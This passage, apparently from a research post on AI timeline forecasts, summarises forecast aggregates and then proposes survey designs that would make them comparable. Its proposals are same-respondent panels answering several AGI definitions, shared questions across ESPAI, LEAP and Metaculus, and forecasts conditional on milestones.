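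> Nine forecasts of eight kinds of advanced AI, made between December 2024 and November 2026, give an average chance of about 41% that such AI will arrive by 2035 and more than 50% that it will arrive by 2050. Other reasonable ways of selecting and grouping the forecasts give 40% to 54% by 2035. Some of the forecasts assume that nothing slows development. The year by which the chance reaches 50% ranges from 2028 to 2098 across individual forecasts.

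This is longer than "AGI by 2040". It is still short enough for a caption.

### Surveys that would make sources comparable

Better reporting can't make up for a comparison that nobody made when the forecasts were collected. In mid-2026, for example, Metaculus users put weakly general AI at September 2027 and general AI at November 2030. They also expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. If medians simply added, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before general AI.

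The three forecasts may still be consistent, because the 28-month forecast has a long tail (its upper quartile is 117 months) that would push the combined date later. The three questions also had about 1,800, 1,900 and 357 forecasters, who were not all the same people. If the same people had answered all three, anyone could check whether each person's answers were consistent.

Asking the same people about several definitions would be more useful than another large survey with its own definition. A panel could answer LEAP's AGI question, then a version that adds physical work, another without the cost limit and another that requires widespread use. Because each person answers every version on the same date and each version changes only one feature, the difference between their answers estimates how much that feature moves the forecast.

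Asking the same people both versions of a question also requires far fewer respondents. If answers have variance σ² and a person's answers to the two versions have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n* when the same *n* people answer both, and 2σ²/*n* when separate groups of *n* answer one each. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 people answering both versions give as precise an estimate as two groups of 1,000 answering one each.

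A weakness of this design is that people who see both questions will try to be consistent. Researchers who answered 2042 for HLMI and then saw the FAOL question on the next page would probably notice the inconsistency, and the 56-year gap might vanish. That would be informative, but it would hide how people answer when they see only one wording, which readers have to assume was the case in most surveys. A random part of the sample should therefore see a single version, and the rest should see several in random order.

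Sources that keep their own definitions could each add one shared question with identical wording. ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus could then continue their existing series, and the gap between each group's answers to the two questions would provide a conversion based on data rather than on a lag borrowed from elsewhere. Every source should also collect the probability that the event ever happens, separately from its date, and publish anonymised individual answers. LEAP's unconditional median could then be calculated rather than estimated as "the late 2050s".

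Panels could also ask forecasters how new evidence would change their forecasts. The commenter who noticed that Kokotajlo and Lifland weren't converging asked which milestones would settle their differences, and the replies didn't name any. A survey could, for example, ask every respondent for two AGI dates, one if METR's time horizon passes a stated length by the end of next year and one if it doesn't. After that, readers would know which date applied and wouldn't have to use other people's revisions to guess how far to move an old forecast.
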